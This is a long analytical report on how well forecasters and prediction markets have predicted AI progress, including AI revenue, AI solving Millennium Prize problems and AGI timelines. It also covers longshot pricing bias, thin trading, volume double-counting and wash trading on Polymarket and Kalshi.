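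Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold. *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, also slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, with a forecast of $18 billion against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

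By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. The share rose from about 0.4% to only 0.625%. People who follow AI closely seem to have expected others to worry about it sooner than they did, though Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. Respondents were furthest off on chemical, biological and nuclear threats because they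 doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. A company's rating is partly a policy decision, so it is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than a test score.

Forecasters therefore overestimate some real-world effects of AI and underestimate others. The same correction won't work for both a contract on AI revenue and a contract on public opinion about AI.

### Famous mathematics problems

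In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several automatic checkers the next day.

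These results give a rare chance to score bold forecasts about AI. The Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa posed the first question in the table below, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. The expert panel's forecast comes from AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The rest are play-money prices from five Manifold markets: *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030*, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X* and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027*.

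| Event | Forecasters | Date | Chance | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | Metaculus users | not recorded | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| AI writes out a Riemann proof by end of 2025 | Manifold traders | Dec 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | Manifold traders | July 2025 | 31% | Yes | 0.48 |
| AI solves one, or helps substantially, by 2030 | Expert panel | Aug–Sept 2025 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
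| AI solves one by end of 2027 or 2028 | Manifold traders | Feb 2026 | 27% | Yes | 0.53 |
| AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | Manifold traders | April 2026 | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027 | Manifold traders | April 2026 | 3% | No | 0.0009 |

The scores are based on what happened, and the sites may settle some questions differently. For example, Manifold's market on 129 conjectures counts a joint effort by a person and an AI only if the AI did more than 90% of the work. The title of the market in the fifth row gives 2028 as the deadline, but its closing date is in 2027.

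The forecasts implied that about one of the seven events would happen, and four did. This is weaker evidence than it seems that forecasters expect too little progress, because all four came from the same burst of progress. They are closer to a single event with a 20% to 31% chance, and such events should happen fairly often. The two questions about 2025 were also easy, at least once their deadlines were near.

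The forecasts look worse given how soon the event came. If traders had spread their 31% evenly over the four and a half years from July 2025 to the end of 2029, only about 10% would fall before the end of 2026. The experts were more cautious still. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. That round of the panel included 277 experts (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

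The score also depends on which market is used. In July 2025, two other Manifold markets gave different forecasts for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029, while *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem*, with almost the same title, gave 31%. Each had only about 50 traders. Using the first market instead of the one in the table would lower the Brier score from 0.48 to 0.20.

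Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis itself were further off. In November 2025, the median date among 21 forecasters on a Metaculus question was December 2059. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus' projection was in the 2040s by July 2026 and about 2035 just before the proof. In February 2026, the 16 traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028* gave a 75% chance that nobody would prove it in time.

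In August OpenAI's unreleased Astra model solved ten major open problems (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), and in October the company released 722 more manuscripts. Despite these warnings, Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen*, called the November proof a huge surprise. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that mathematicians were no closer to solving that problem than a week earlier.

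Looking only at problems that AI solved would exaggerate the bias. In *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, Metaculus asked how many of the listed unsolved problems AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. The answer was one or none, the lowest option. Forecasters had given a 29.3% chance to exactly two and 8.1% to more than two, so they expected slightly too much progress.

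Evidence from real-money markets is harder to use. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded*, which copies Kalshi's prices, showed a 3% chance of an award before 2027 and a 38% chance before 2030, as of June 2026. These contracts pay out only when the Clay Institute announces a prize, so the proofs haven't settled them, and 3% may turn out to be a good forecast.

### The revision test

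A forecast can show signs of bias before its question resolves. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance today but expects to put it at 70% next month. She already has a reason to believe 70%, so she should say so now. In symbols, if pₜ is the forecast at time t,

E[pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at time t] = pₜ.

The expected value of the next forecast should equal the current forecast, so revisions should average zero. If someone can predict the direction of revisions from information the forecaster already has, the forecasts are biased or slow to use news.

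An average price change of zero doesn't mean equally many rises and falls, as with the leaders' prices in the monthly "best AI model" events. Suppose a contract stands at 30% and each month there is a 20% chance that a strong new model will raise it to 50%. If no such model appears, the price should fall to 25%, because 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30.

The rule also limits how often large jumps should occur. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, Kalshi's price for somebody settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. If 5% prices are calibrated, no more than one in ten should ever reach 50%, because otherwise the average later price would be above 5%. One such jump is consistent with a reasonable starting price, but Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the new price was an overreaction.

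The rule holds exactly for the probability that something happens by a fixed date, but only roughly for a median date. A calibrated median will often drift later while the event has yet to happen. For example, if an event has a constant 2% chance of happening each year, its median date is always about 35 years away, so each year without it moves the median a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

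### Dates for artificial general intelligence

The Metaculus crowd's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to RAND's report. Someone who had bet every year that the date would move earlier would usually have been right. Forecasters seem to have expected AI to advance too slowly and to have only partly corrected their error.

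But we have only one history to judge from, and most of the movement may have a single cause. In 2020 nobody knew how capable larger language models would become. A well-calibrated forecaster could have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2070 and a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years. If language models then improved greatly, her median would have had to move decades earlier, and if they had stalled, it might have moved decades later. Even if each year's move were independent and equally likely to go either way, six moves in the same direction would happen about 3% of the time, and people are more likely to discuss a question whose forecast has moved a lot.

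The site's median also includes old forecasts that many users haven't updated, so it can take years to reflect a single change in opinion. It keeps moving as those users return or new ones join. Mowshowitz makes this point about the 2035 date for the Riemann hypothesis, which he assumes was later than forecasters believed. This lag makes the median's movement predictable, and so the median is biased, but it doesn't prove that active forecasters expect AI to advance too slowly.

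Forecasts have also moved later at times. Early in 2025, a Metaculus question on AGI that also required robotics abilities had a median of mid-2030. If RAND's 2033 refers to the same question, the date moved about three years later over the following year. The AI Futures Project's staff likewise expected AGI later at the end of 2025 than at the beginning. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a related question about AI solving a Millennium problem without human help, had a median of December 2033 in January 2025, July 2036 in July, and June 2035 in November.

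Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale, between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Although 264 people answered, their revisions are close to a single observation, because they had all watched the same nine months of progress. A stronger test of forecast revisions would cover many separate periods and many AI questions whose outcomes depend on different causes.

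Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also differ from each other by more than most of these revisions. In spring 2026, the panel's median dates, assuming AGI arrives this century, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, some 15 years later than the Metaculus crowd's. Part of the gap comes from the panel's demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

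A few markets related to AGI have resolved, and they erred in the other direction. Early in 2025, traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi, and Manifold's traders put the chance of AGI itself arriving in 2025 at 14%. None of this happened. Traders already considered "no" more likely in each case, so the outcomes are only weak evidence about whether they expected AI to advance too fast. The prices could also have been high because traders generally overpay for unlikely outcomes, whether or not they involve AI.

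## Are unlikely outcomes overpriced?

Traders on Polymarket paid 27 cents for a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2025, which may have been too much simply because the outcome was unlikely. Betting researchers have documented a tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones since the 1940s, first at racetracks, and call it the favourite–longshot bias. Two large studies of trades on Polymarket and Kalshi find this bias in some subjects. Neither gives a result for AI alone, and the nearest available figure is for Polymarket's technology category.

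### Three averages of the same trades

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for the bias in 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts. They call any purchase below 10 cents a longshot and any purchase at 90 cents or more a favourite. Cheap "no" contracts count as longshots too, because when "yes" costs 92 cents, a buyer of "no" at 8 cents is backing the unlikely side. For each purchase in a resolved market, they worked out what the buyer would have made by holding the contract to the end, before fees:

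return = (payoff − price) / price.

A 5-cent contract returns 1,900% if it wins and −100% if it loses. If prices match the true chances, returns should average zero.

One can calculate that average return by weighting every contract, every dollar or every event equally.

| What counts equally | Longshot return | 95% range | Favourite return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
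| Dollars | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Events | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

Favourites made a small profit on every measure. The same longshot purchases made a loss when measured by contract or by dollar, but a gain when measured by event.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose traders bought longshots in three events:

| Event | Contracts | Money spent | Return |
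|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1,000 | +40% |
| B | 8 | $1,000 | −10% on each |
| C | 1 | $8,000 | −20% |

The average across the ten contracts is −6% because eight of them belong to event B. The average across the three events is +3%. Weighted by dollars, the average is −13% because most of the $10,000 went into event C.

Polymarket's trades follow the same pattern. Events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns, which accounts for nearly all of the ten-point gap between average returns weighted by event and by contract. The events that drew the most longshot money also did worse, which lowers the average return per dollar. Without the ten largest events, the loss per dollar falls from 19.3% to 10.6%.

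The results also depend on the price cut-off for longshots and on which closing dates are included. If only contracts below 5 cents count as longshots, the loss by contract nearly disappears (−0.5%). If the cut-off is 20 cents, all three averages are negative, including the one by event (−4.9%). Among markets due to close by 29 December 2025, three months before the data end, the return by contract was +31%. The 6.3% loss therefore comes from markets due to close later, some of which had not resolved when the data ended.

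### When right prices look wrong

Averages by contract and by event have another weakness, even if every price is right. Suppose a contract trades at 5 cents and people spend $1 to buy 20 of them. The price is then equally likely to move to 1 cent or 9 cents. If it falls to 1 cent, everyone loses interest, but if it rises to 9 cents, the contract gets attention and people spend $9 on 100 more.

If all these prices equal the true chances, the 20 contracts in the quiet case cost $1 and are worth 20 cents on average, a return of −80%. The 120 contracts in the busy case cost $10 and are worth $10.80 on average, a return of +8%. The average of the two returns is −36%, which looks like severe overpricing, even though buyers spent $11 in total and got back $11 on average.

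If people buy more when a price falls, the error goes the other way. The average by dollar avoids this problem, so it is the fairer test of whether prices are right, but it is also the noisiest because a few big events dominate it. For Polymarket as a whole, its 95% range includes zero, so the 19.3% loss could be due to chance.

The error in these trades is small when measured as a probability. People spent $274 million on longshots at an average price of 1.17 cents, which implies a 1.17% chance of winning. About 0.94% of those contracts won. The difference is less than a quarter of a percentage point, but buyers lost 19% of their money because the price was so low.

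The errors in probability were larger for contracts priced nearer the middle of the range. With each contract weighted equally, those bought at around 35 to 40 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at around 60 to 65 cents paid out about 7 points more often. The 6-point error was the largest for prices between 4 and 50 cents. The contract on OpenAI announcing AGI was priced at 27 cents, so if it had been typical, its true chance would have been at least 21%. If the real chance was far lower, the usual overpricing explains only part of the price.

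### Technology contracts

Polymarket's technology category, which mixes AI with everything else in technology, had 3,656 resolved contracts in the data of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe.

| Subject | Longshots, by contract | Longshots, by dollar | Favourites, by dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | −20.7% | −18.9% | +0.85% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.42% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.54% |
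| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% | +0.83% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +1.83% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.03% |
| Sport | +2.4% | +18.1% | +0.14% |

The two technology figures for longshots, by contract and by dollar, are close, which is reassuring because they are far apart for finance and weather. The 95% range is −35.7% to −5.6% by contract and −42.3% to +4.5% by dollar, which includes zero.

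A few surprises could have changed the technology result. Traders bought longshots in 3,647 contracts. If one losing contract, bought at an average of 1 cent, had won instead, its return would have been +9,900% rather than −100%, and the average return would have risen by 2.7 percentage points. Eight such wins would have erased the 20.7% loss. Surprises like this happen in AI, and a single one can make several contracts win.

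The favourites are better evidence. Technology contracts bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.8% on either measure, and both ranges exclude zero. That is about what they would earn if longshots were worth a fifth less than their price. For example, if a 5-cent "yes" has a 4% chance, the matching "no" at 95 cents has a 96% chance and earns 1.1% on average.

This counts against Silver's view that traders on prediction markets overrate favourites, at least for technology contracts above 90 cents. But weather contracts fit his view well. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 events on a city's highest temperature on a given day. Each event had several temperature ranges, and exactly one could win. Two days before the day's peak, longshots were overpriced by about 0.9 points. Six hours before the peak, contracts at 75 to 95 cents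 were overpriced by about 10 points, apparently because traders became too sure of the leading range.

Qiu and Qiu then tested simple betting rules on a later month. Betting against longshots won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.23% after fees. Betting against favourites won only 20.7% of the time but made about 51%. That return came from just 184 trades and was based on average prices that a trader might not have been able to get. The monthly "best AI model" events also have one winner among several named answers and a public source that everyone watches. Traders may become too sure of the leader there too, as they did about OpenAI in August 2025.

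### What a 20% loss means for a forecast

Losing a fifth of the stake on average is a terrible deal for a buyer, but it implies only a small error when the price is read as a forecast. If the 20% loss applied at exactly 5 cents, the true chance would be 4% rather than 5%. Under the range of losses for technology contracts, with each contract counted equally, the true chance would be between 3.2% and 4.7%.

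Suppose a company would lose $1 million if a rival released a certain AI product this quarter, and could avoid the loss by preparing now. At a 5% chance, preparing is worth up to $50,000. At 4%, it is worth up to $40,000. Correcting the chance from 5% to 4% affects the decision only if preparing costs between those two amounts, and the company's estimate of the loss is probably less precise than that 20% reduction.

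The correction matters more to someone who adds up many small chances. If 20 separate AI risks are each priced at 5 cents, she would expect one of them to happen on average, or 0.8 after a 20% correction. The same percentage may not fit every cheap contract, because the technology result is an average across contracts priced from a fraction of a cent to 10 cents.

### How the bias varies by subject and horizon

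Le measured the same tendency with calibration slopes, using 353 million trades up to the end of 2025 from Jonathan Becker's collection. If the intercept is near zero, a slope above 1 means longshots are overpriced and favourites underpriced. The table gives some of the Kalshi slopes. For contracts more than a month from closing, the last column applies the slope to a price of 70 cents, assuming a zero intercept.

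| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month | 70 cents over a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 76% |
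| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon. A week before closing, the slope was 1.83, so a 70-cent political contract had about an 83% chance:

0.70^1.83 / (0.70^1.83 + 0.30^1.83) ≈ 0.83.

Applying the same slope to a price of 5 cents would give a probability of about 0.5%. That is a far bigger correction than the one for technology longshots on Polymarket, where a fall from 5% to 4% corresponds to a slope of only 1.08.

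Most subjects had higher slopes more than a month before closing than in the last day. That would matter for AI, where the interesting questions are often months or years from closing, but Le did not estimate a slope for AI or technology. For Polymarket, Le put technology launches in a leftover group with celebrity events and internet memes, and that group held 42.5% of the contracts.

A price of 70 cents on a contract more than a month out could imply a probability anywhere from 69% to 81%, depending on which row of the table AI resembles. When Le tested the model on a subject it had not seen, it predicted the slopes badly. About half of the raw variation in the slopes was noise. The exchanges differed even within politics. More than a month ahead, the slope was 1.73 on Kalshi and 1.08 on Polymarket, so 70 cents would imply 81% on Kalshi but 71% on Polymarket.

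Political prices on Kalshi were less well calibrated in large trades than in single-contract trades. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of one contract. One would expect the opposite if people who bet more knew more. On Polymarket the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, and sports markets showed no such pattern on either exchange.

### Who loses on Kalshi

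Kalshi's records show who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) used these records to study 46,282 contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025. They recorded each contract's last price on its closing day and any available prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. About two-thirds of the prices were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more.

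Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents made small profits. Makers lost an average of 9.6% per contract, while takers lost 31.5%. Both sides can lose on average because a 5-cent contract has the same weight in these averages as a 95-cent one. In dollars, one side's loss is the other's gain before fees.

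The loss on cheap Kalshi contracts is much larger than any Polymarket average. The samples differ, since the Kalshi prices come from the last ten days of trading, and many from the final trade, when an unlikely outcome may already be nearly impossible. Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent also adds to the losses, whereas Polymarket allows prices below 1 cent. If the true chance is one in a thousand, a 1-cent contract loses 90% on average.

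A regression gives a gentler picture for "yes" contracts. With profit and price both in cents,

average profit before fees = −1.74 + 0.034 × price.

Buyers at 5 cents lose about 1.6 cents per contract on average, which implies the outcome has a 3.4% chance of happening, while buyers at 95 cents gain an average of 1.5 cents.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports from 41.6 million Kalshi trades that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". These traders might like long odds, or they might like betting that something will happen. If they simply liked "yes", they would overpay for it at 50 cents too, but the equation above gives an average error of less than a tenth of a cent at that price. This suggests that long odds attract them. That is the milder problem for AI markets, because a liking for long odds would inflate the prices of only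 the unlikely contracts, while a liking for "yes" would inflate the price of every contract on an AI advance.

This study of Kalshi had no AI category either. The bias appeared across subjects but was weaker in politics and entertainment than elsewhere, whereas Le found politics the most biased subject. The difference may come from weighting. Bürgi and colleagues counted each daily price once, while Le's main slopes give more weight to large trades, and prices were most compressed in large political trades. The bias also seemed weaker in early 2025 than in 2024.

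### Why would longshots cost too much?

Perhaps people misjudge small chances. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of Kalshi in which traders disagree with each other and are also wrong on average. If the true chance is q, the average trader believes

q + β(0.5 − q),

so that β measures how far beliefs move towards 50%. The model fitted the returns best with β between 0.06 and 0.12. At 0.09, the average trader thinks that a 5% event has a 9% chance. With β at zero, the model fails. Makers should then earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, because takers with extreme opinions overpay them, but in reality makers lost money on those contracts too.

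This explanation fits Polymarket less well. Under the formula, the error is largest for the least likely events, so a 1% chance should seem like 5.4%. Polymarket's longshots, priced at 1.17 cents on average, were off by less than a quarter of a percentage point, and the large errors were in the middle of the price range. Sports markets also didn't show the bias, although people who misjudge small chances should misjudge them there too.

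Another possibility is that people judge the odds correctly but enjoy the small chance of a big win, as lottery players do. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested this by identifying, each month, the 10% of accounts that had most favoured longshots over the previous six months. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, so some traders do have a lasting preference for longshots. But they lost 22.0%, only slightly more than everyone else's 20.3%. The researchers conclude that the losses don't come from a special group of gamblers.

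The result shows that the losses are widespread, but a taste for long odds could still be causing them. Everyone who buys a contract at the same moment pays about the same price. If keen gamblers push a contract from 4 cents to 5, an occasional buyer at 5 cents loses as much per dollar as they do, so the two groups should have similar returns.

Inexperience is easier to reject as an explanation, because accounts in all five experience groups lost money on longshots, with losses ranging from 38% among the least experienced to 22% among the most. Traders neglecting some contracts doesn't explain the losses either, because the loss was largest, at 29%, in contracts that had already seen the most trading.

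Other traders may not correct the price because betting against an unlikely outcome earns so little. A trader who thinks a 5-cent contract has a 4% chance of paying out can buy "no" at 95 cents, but she expects to make only 1 cent on average and to lose all 95 cents one time in 25. Kalshi's general fee takes a third of a cent of that profit. The gap between buying and selling prices may take more, since Dubach found in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that gaps on Polymarket are much wider for unlikely outcomes. Her money is also tied up until the question resolves, which may take years for questions about AI.

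These costs could allow a one-cent pricing error to persist, but the direct tests don't suggest that they are the main reason longshots are overpriced. Longshots on Polymarket lost 5% by contract and 21% by dollar even in markets without fees. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also looked at a rule that reduces the cash needed to bet against several outcomes at once. In a race with three candidates, creating a "yes" and a "no" contract for each would normally take $3. Where the rule applies, $1 is enough to create one "yes" for each candidate, because only one of them can pay out. If a shortage of cash kept longshots expensive, they should be cheaper under this rule. Instead, the losses were bigger, at 26% per dollar against 10% elsewhere. But the comparison is between different events, so the rule may not have caused the bigger losses.

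Part of the measured loss comes from the gap between buying and selling offers rather than from mistaken beliefs. Suppose the highest offer to buy a contract is 4 cents, the lowest offer to sell is 6 cents and the true chance is 5%. Someone who buys at 6 cents loses 17% on average, even though the midpoint is a perfect forecast. On Polymarket, counting contracts equally, longshot buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31%, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. Weighted by dollars, the losses were much closer, at 22% and 18%. For a thinly traded AI contract, the midpoint between the two offers is therefore a better forecast to use than the last price.

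Many buyers also don't plan to hold a longshot until it resolves. A trader might buy a contract on a model release at 4 cents and sell it at 9 after a rumour, without caring whether 4 cents reflected the chance of the release. Where Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could match a longshot purchase to a later sale by the same account, the trades made 9% overall. Contracts with no recorded later sale lost 53%. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because people can sell contracts that have gone up and are left with those that have not. But it shows how longshots can stay popular even when holding them to the end loses money on average.

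None of these tests identifies a single cause. Most of the evidence fits a mild misjudgement of the odds that persists because traders gain little by correcting it. But buyers could also lose this much because sellers had better information, and the trades don't show what the sellers knew.

### Two dozen companies and one winner

Many contracts in the monthly "best AI model" events are longshots because only one company can win. The "yes" prices should add up to about $1, so no more than ten companies can be at 10 cents or above. If the favourite is at 70 cents, at most three others can reach 10 cents, so at least 21 contracts in a 25-contract event are longshots, whatever traders think of long odds.

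The return figures exclude placeholders that nobody trades, but many longshots remain. Traders could bet on eleven named companies in January 2026, and if the favourite was priced at 70 cents, at least seven of them would have been longshots.

The contracts in each monthly market depend on the same result, so if the favourite wins, every outsider loses. If favourites are correctly priced at 70 cents, they win six months in a row about 12% of the time. With seven outsiders a month, an analyst would then have 42 longshots that all returned −100%, and might conclude that cheap AI contracts are worthless. If just one of those longshots had won at a price of 2 cents, the average return would have been about +19%.

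The choice of average therefore matters more for AI events than for a yes-or-no question. Across all subjects on Polymarket, longshots in events with 11 to 25 contracts, about the size of the monthly AI events, lost 15% when each contract counted equally but gained 32% when each event did. But longshots in events with two to five contracts gained on both measures, and those in events with more than 25 lost on both.

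A reader can check a single event for overpriced longshots by adding up the prices. Suppose the favourite is at 70 cents, the runner-up is at 20 and 18 outsiders are at 1 cent each. The total is $1.08, which is 8 cents too much. The usual fix is to divide every price by 1.08, which lowers the favourite to 65%. But if only the outsiders are overpriced, the 8 cents should be subtracted from their prices, leaving the favourite at 70% and each outsider at about 0.6%. Kalshi's minimum price means the second correction makes more sense there for companies with almost no chance.

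## What thin trading and long waits do to prices

A price that is a few cents wrong stays wrong unless somebody can profit by trading against it. On many AI contracts nobody can earn much that way, because few people are offering to trade and the payout may be years off.

### Prices that $31 can move

Technology accounts for only about 1.1% of the money in the 2022–26 Polymarket data. Within that category, the monthly "best AI model" events nominally draw millions of dollars, but some other AI contracts are tiny. The figures below are for Polymarket in 2026. The April figures come from Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and *Will Meituan have a #1 AI model by June 30?*, and the June figures come from Struct.

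| Contract | Month | Price of "yes" | Standing offers | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2026 | April | 78¢ | $2,600 | $1.82 in a day |
| The same | June | 82¢ | $1,596 | $6,000 in total, 99 traders |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | April | 19¢ | $8,600 | $6 in a day |
| The same | June | not recorded | $9,139 | $78,000 in total, 504 traders |
| Meituan tops the Arena ranking by 30 June | April | 2¢ | $287 | $31 in a day |

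In June a trader bought 99 "yes" contracts on the Olympiad at 70 cents. About a day later, another trader paid $31 for 39 contracts at 81 cents, 11 points higher. Over the following week, one account bought "no" in seven of the next eight trades, spending about $13 in total, and the price stayed near 82 cents. With so few offers standing, the $31 purchase could have moved the price without any news, though there may have been news that justified the rise.

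An order book, the list of standing offers, shows how this happens. Suppose a contract has these offers:

| Offers to buy "yes" | Offers to sell "yes" |
|---|---|
| 50 at 69¢ | 50 at 71¢ |
| 80 at 62¢ | 60 at 74¢ |
| 100 at 55¢ | 100 at 83¢ |

The midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell is 70 cents. An enthusiast orders 150 contracts at up to 80 cents each. She gets 50 at 71 cents and 60 at 74, for $79.90, and her order for the other 40 stays in the book as an offer to buy at 80. The best offer to sell is now 83 cents, so the midpoint is 81.5. Her order, worth about $112, has raised the quoted probability by 11.5 points.

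A trader who is sure that 70% was right can sell the enthusiast those 40 contracts at 80 cents. He expects to make 10 cents on each, or $4 before fees, which is little reward for the time it takes to read the question's rules. Even after he trades, the midpoint is 76 cents until somebody posts new offers to sell.

Dubach measured the gap between the best buying and selling offers on 600 Polymarket contracts in early 2026, most of them on crypto or sport. Near 50 cents, the median gap was 4% of the price, or 2 cents. Below 10 cents, it was 18%, or almost a cent on a 5-cent contract. The 21 contracts between 30 and 40 cents had a median gap of 26%, or about 9 cents, so a quoted 35% there could mean anything from about 30% to 40%. Only about 14% of the amount on offer at the best ten prices was available at the best price, so a trade larger than that would move the price.

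The trade publication Risk.net found similar problems in contracts on finance and the economy. Trading was patchy and single orders caused large price moves, despite nearly $100 billion of total volume on Kalshi and Polymarket (*Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*).

### How $7.5 million went into a contract on Meituan

The Chinese company Meituan had almost no chance of having the best AI model at the end of January 2026. Yet Accrue records $7.5 million of trading in its contract, compared with $1.7 million for Google, which won. Unusual interest in Meituan doesn't explain the volume, since the similar contract in the table above had only $287 on offer three months later.

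How sites count volume may be part of the explanation. Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025) analyzes a real trade in which someone sold 10,000 "yes" contracts at 0.9 cents each and received $90. One buyer bought 3,157 for $28. Polymarket matched the remaining 6,843 with "no" contracts that another trader was selling and redeemed each pair for $1, which gave the "yes" seller $62 and the "no" seller $6,781.

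The volume of this trade is $90 counting the first seller's cash, $6,810 counting the other two traders' cash, or 10,000 counting contracts. Many public dashboards added both sides and reported $6,900. Paradigm invests in Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, but anyone can check its arithmetic against the public record. The two sides' cash can also differ widely on AI contracts. In the market on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2025, Struct lists one match as $1.75 for the "yes" seller and $1,750 for the "no" seller.

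If the $7.5 million for Meituan is a count of contracts rather than dollars spent, people buying "yes" at 0.1 cents could have produced all of it with $7,500. Most of the holdings listed in Accrue's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* were bought at about 0.1 or 99.9 cents.

Buying "no" at 99.9 cents can be a sensible substitute for a savings account. It earns 0.1% if Meituan loses, which beats 4% annual interest as long as the contract settles within about nine days. Such trades are common on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculate that 43% of the money spent in resolved markets on all subjects went on contracts at 90 cents or more.

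Polymarket also pays people to post offers. According to its *Liquidity Rewards*, anyone who leaves an order standing can qualify for a daily payment, and the programme favours offers on both sides close to the midpoint. This makes trading cheaper for others, but a person can collect the reward without having any opinion about Meituan.

Some volume is fake because it comes from wash trades, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to raise volume without really changing anyone's position. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for accounts that keep closing their positions and trade mostly with other accounts that do the same. They classified nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading. The share was 45% in sport and 3% in crypto. It peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025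 and was back at about 20% in October. In one cluster, 200 accounts with similar names traded 116 million contracts, mostly with each other, and lost a total of $57.86. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers do not suggest Polymarket itself was responsible.

The traders probably wanted a new cryptocurrency that they expected Polymarket to give to its most active accounts. Polymarket confirmed the giveaway in October 2025, three months before the Meituan contract settled. Betting on a company with almost no chance of winning was the cheapest way to trade many contracts, because $1,000 buys a million contracts at 0.1 cents each. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody appears to have tested the Meituan trades for it.

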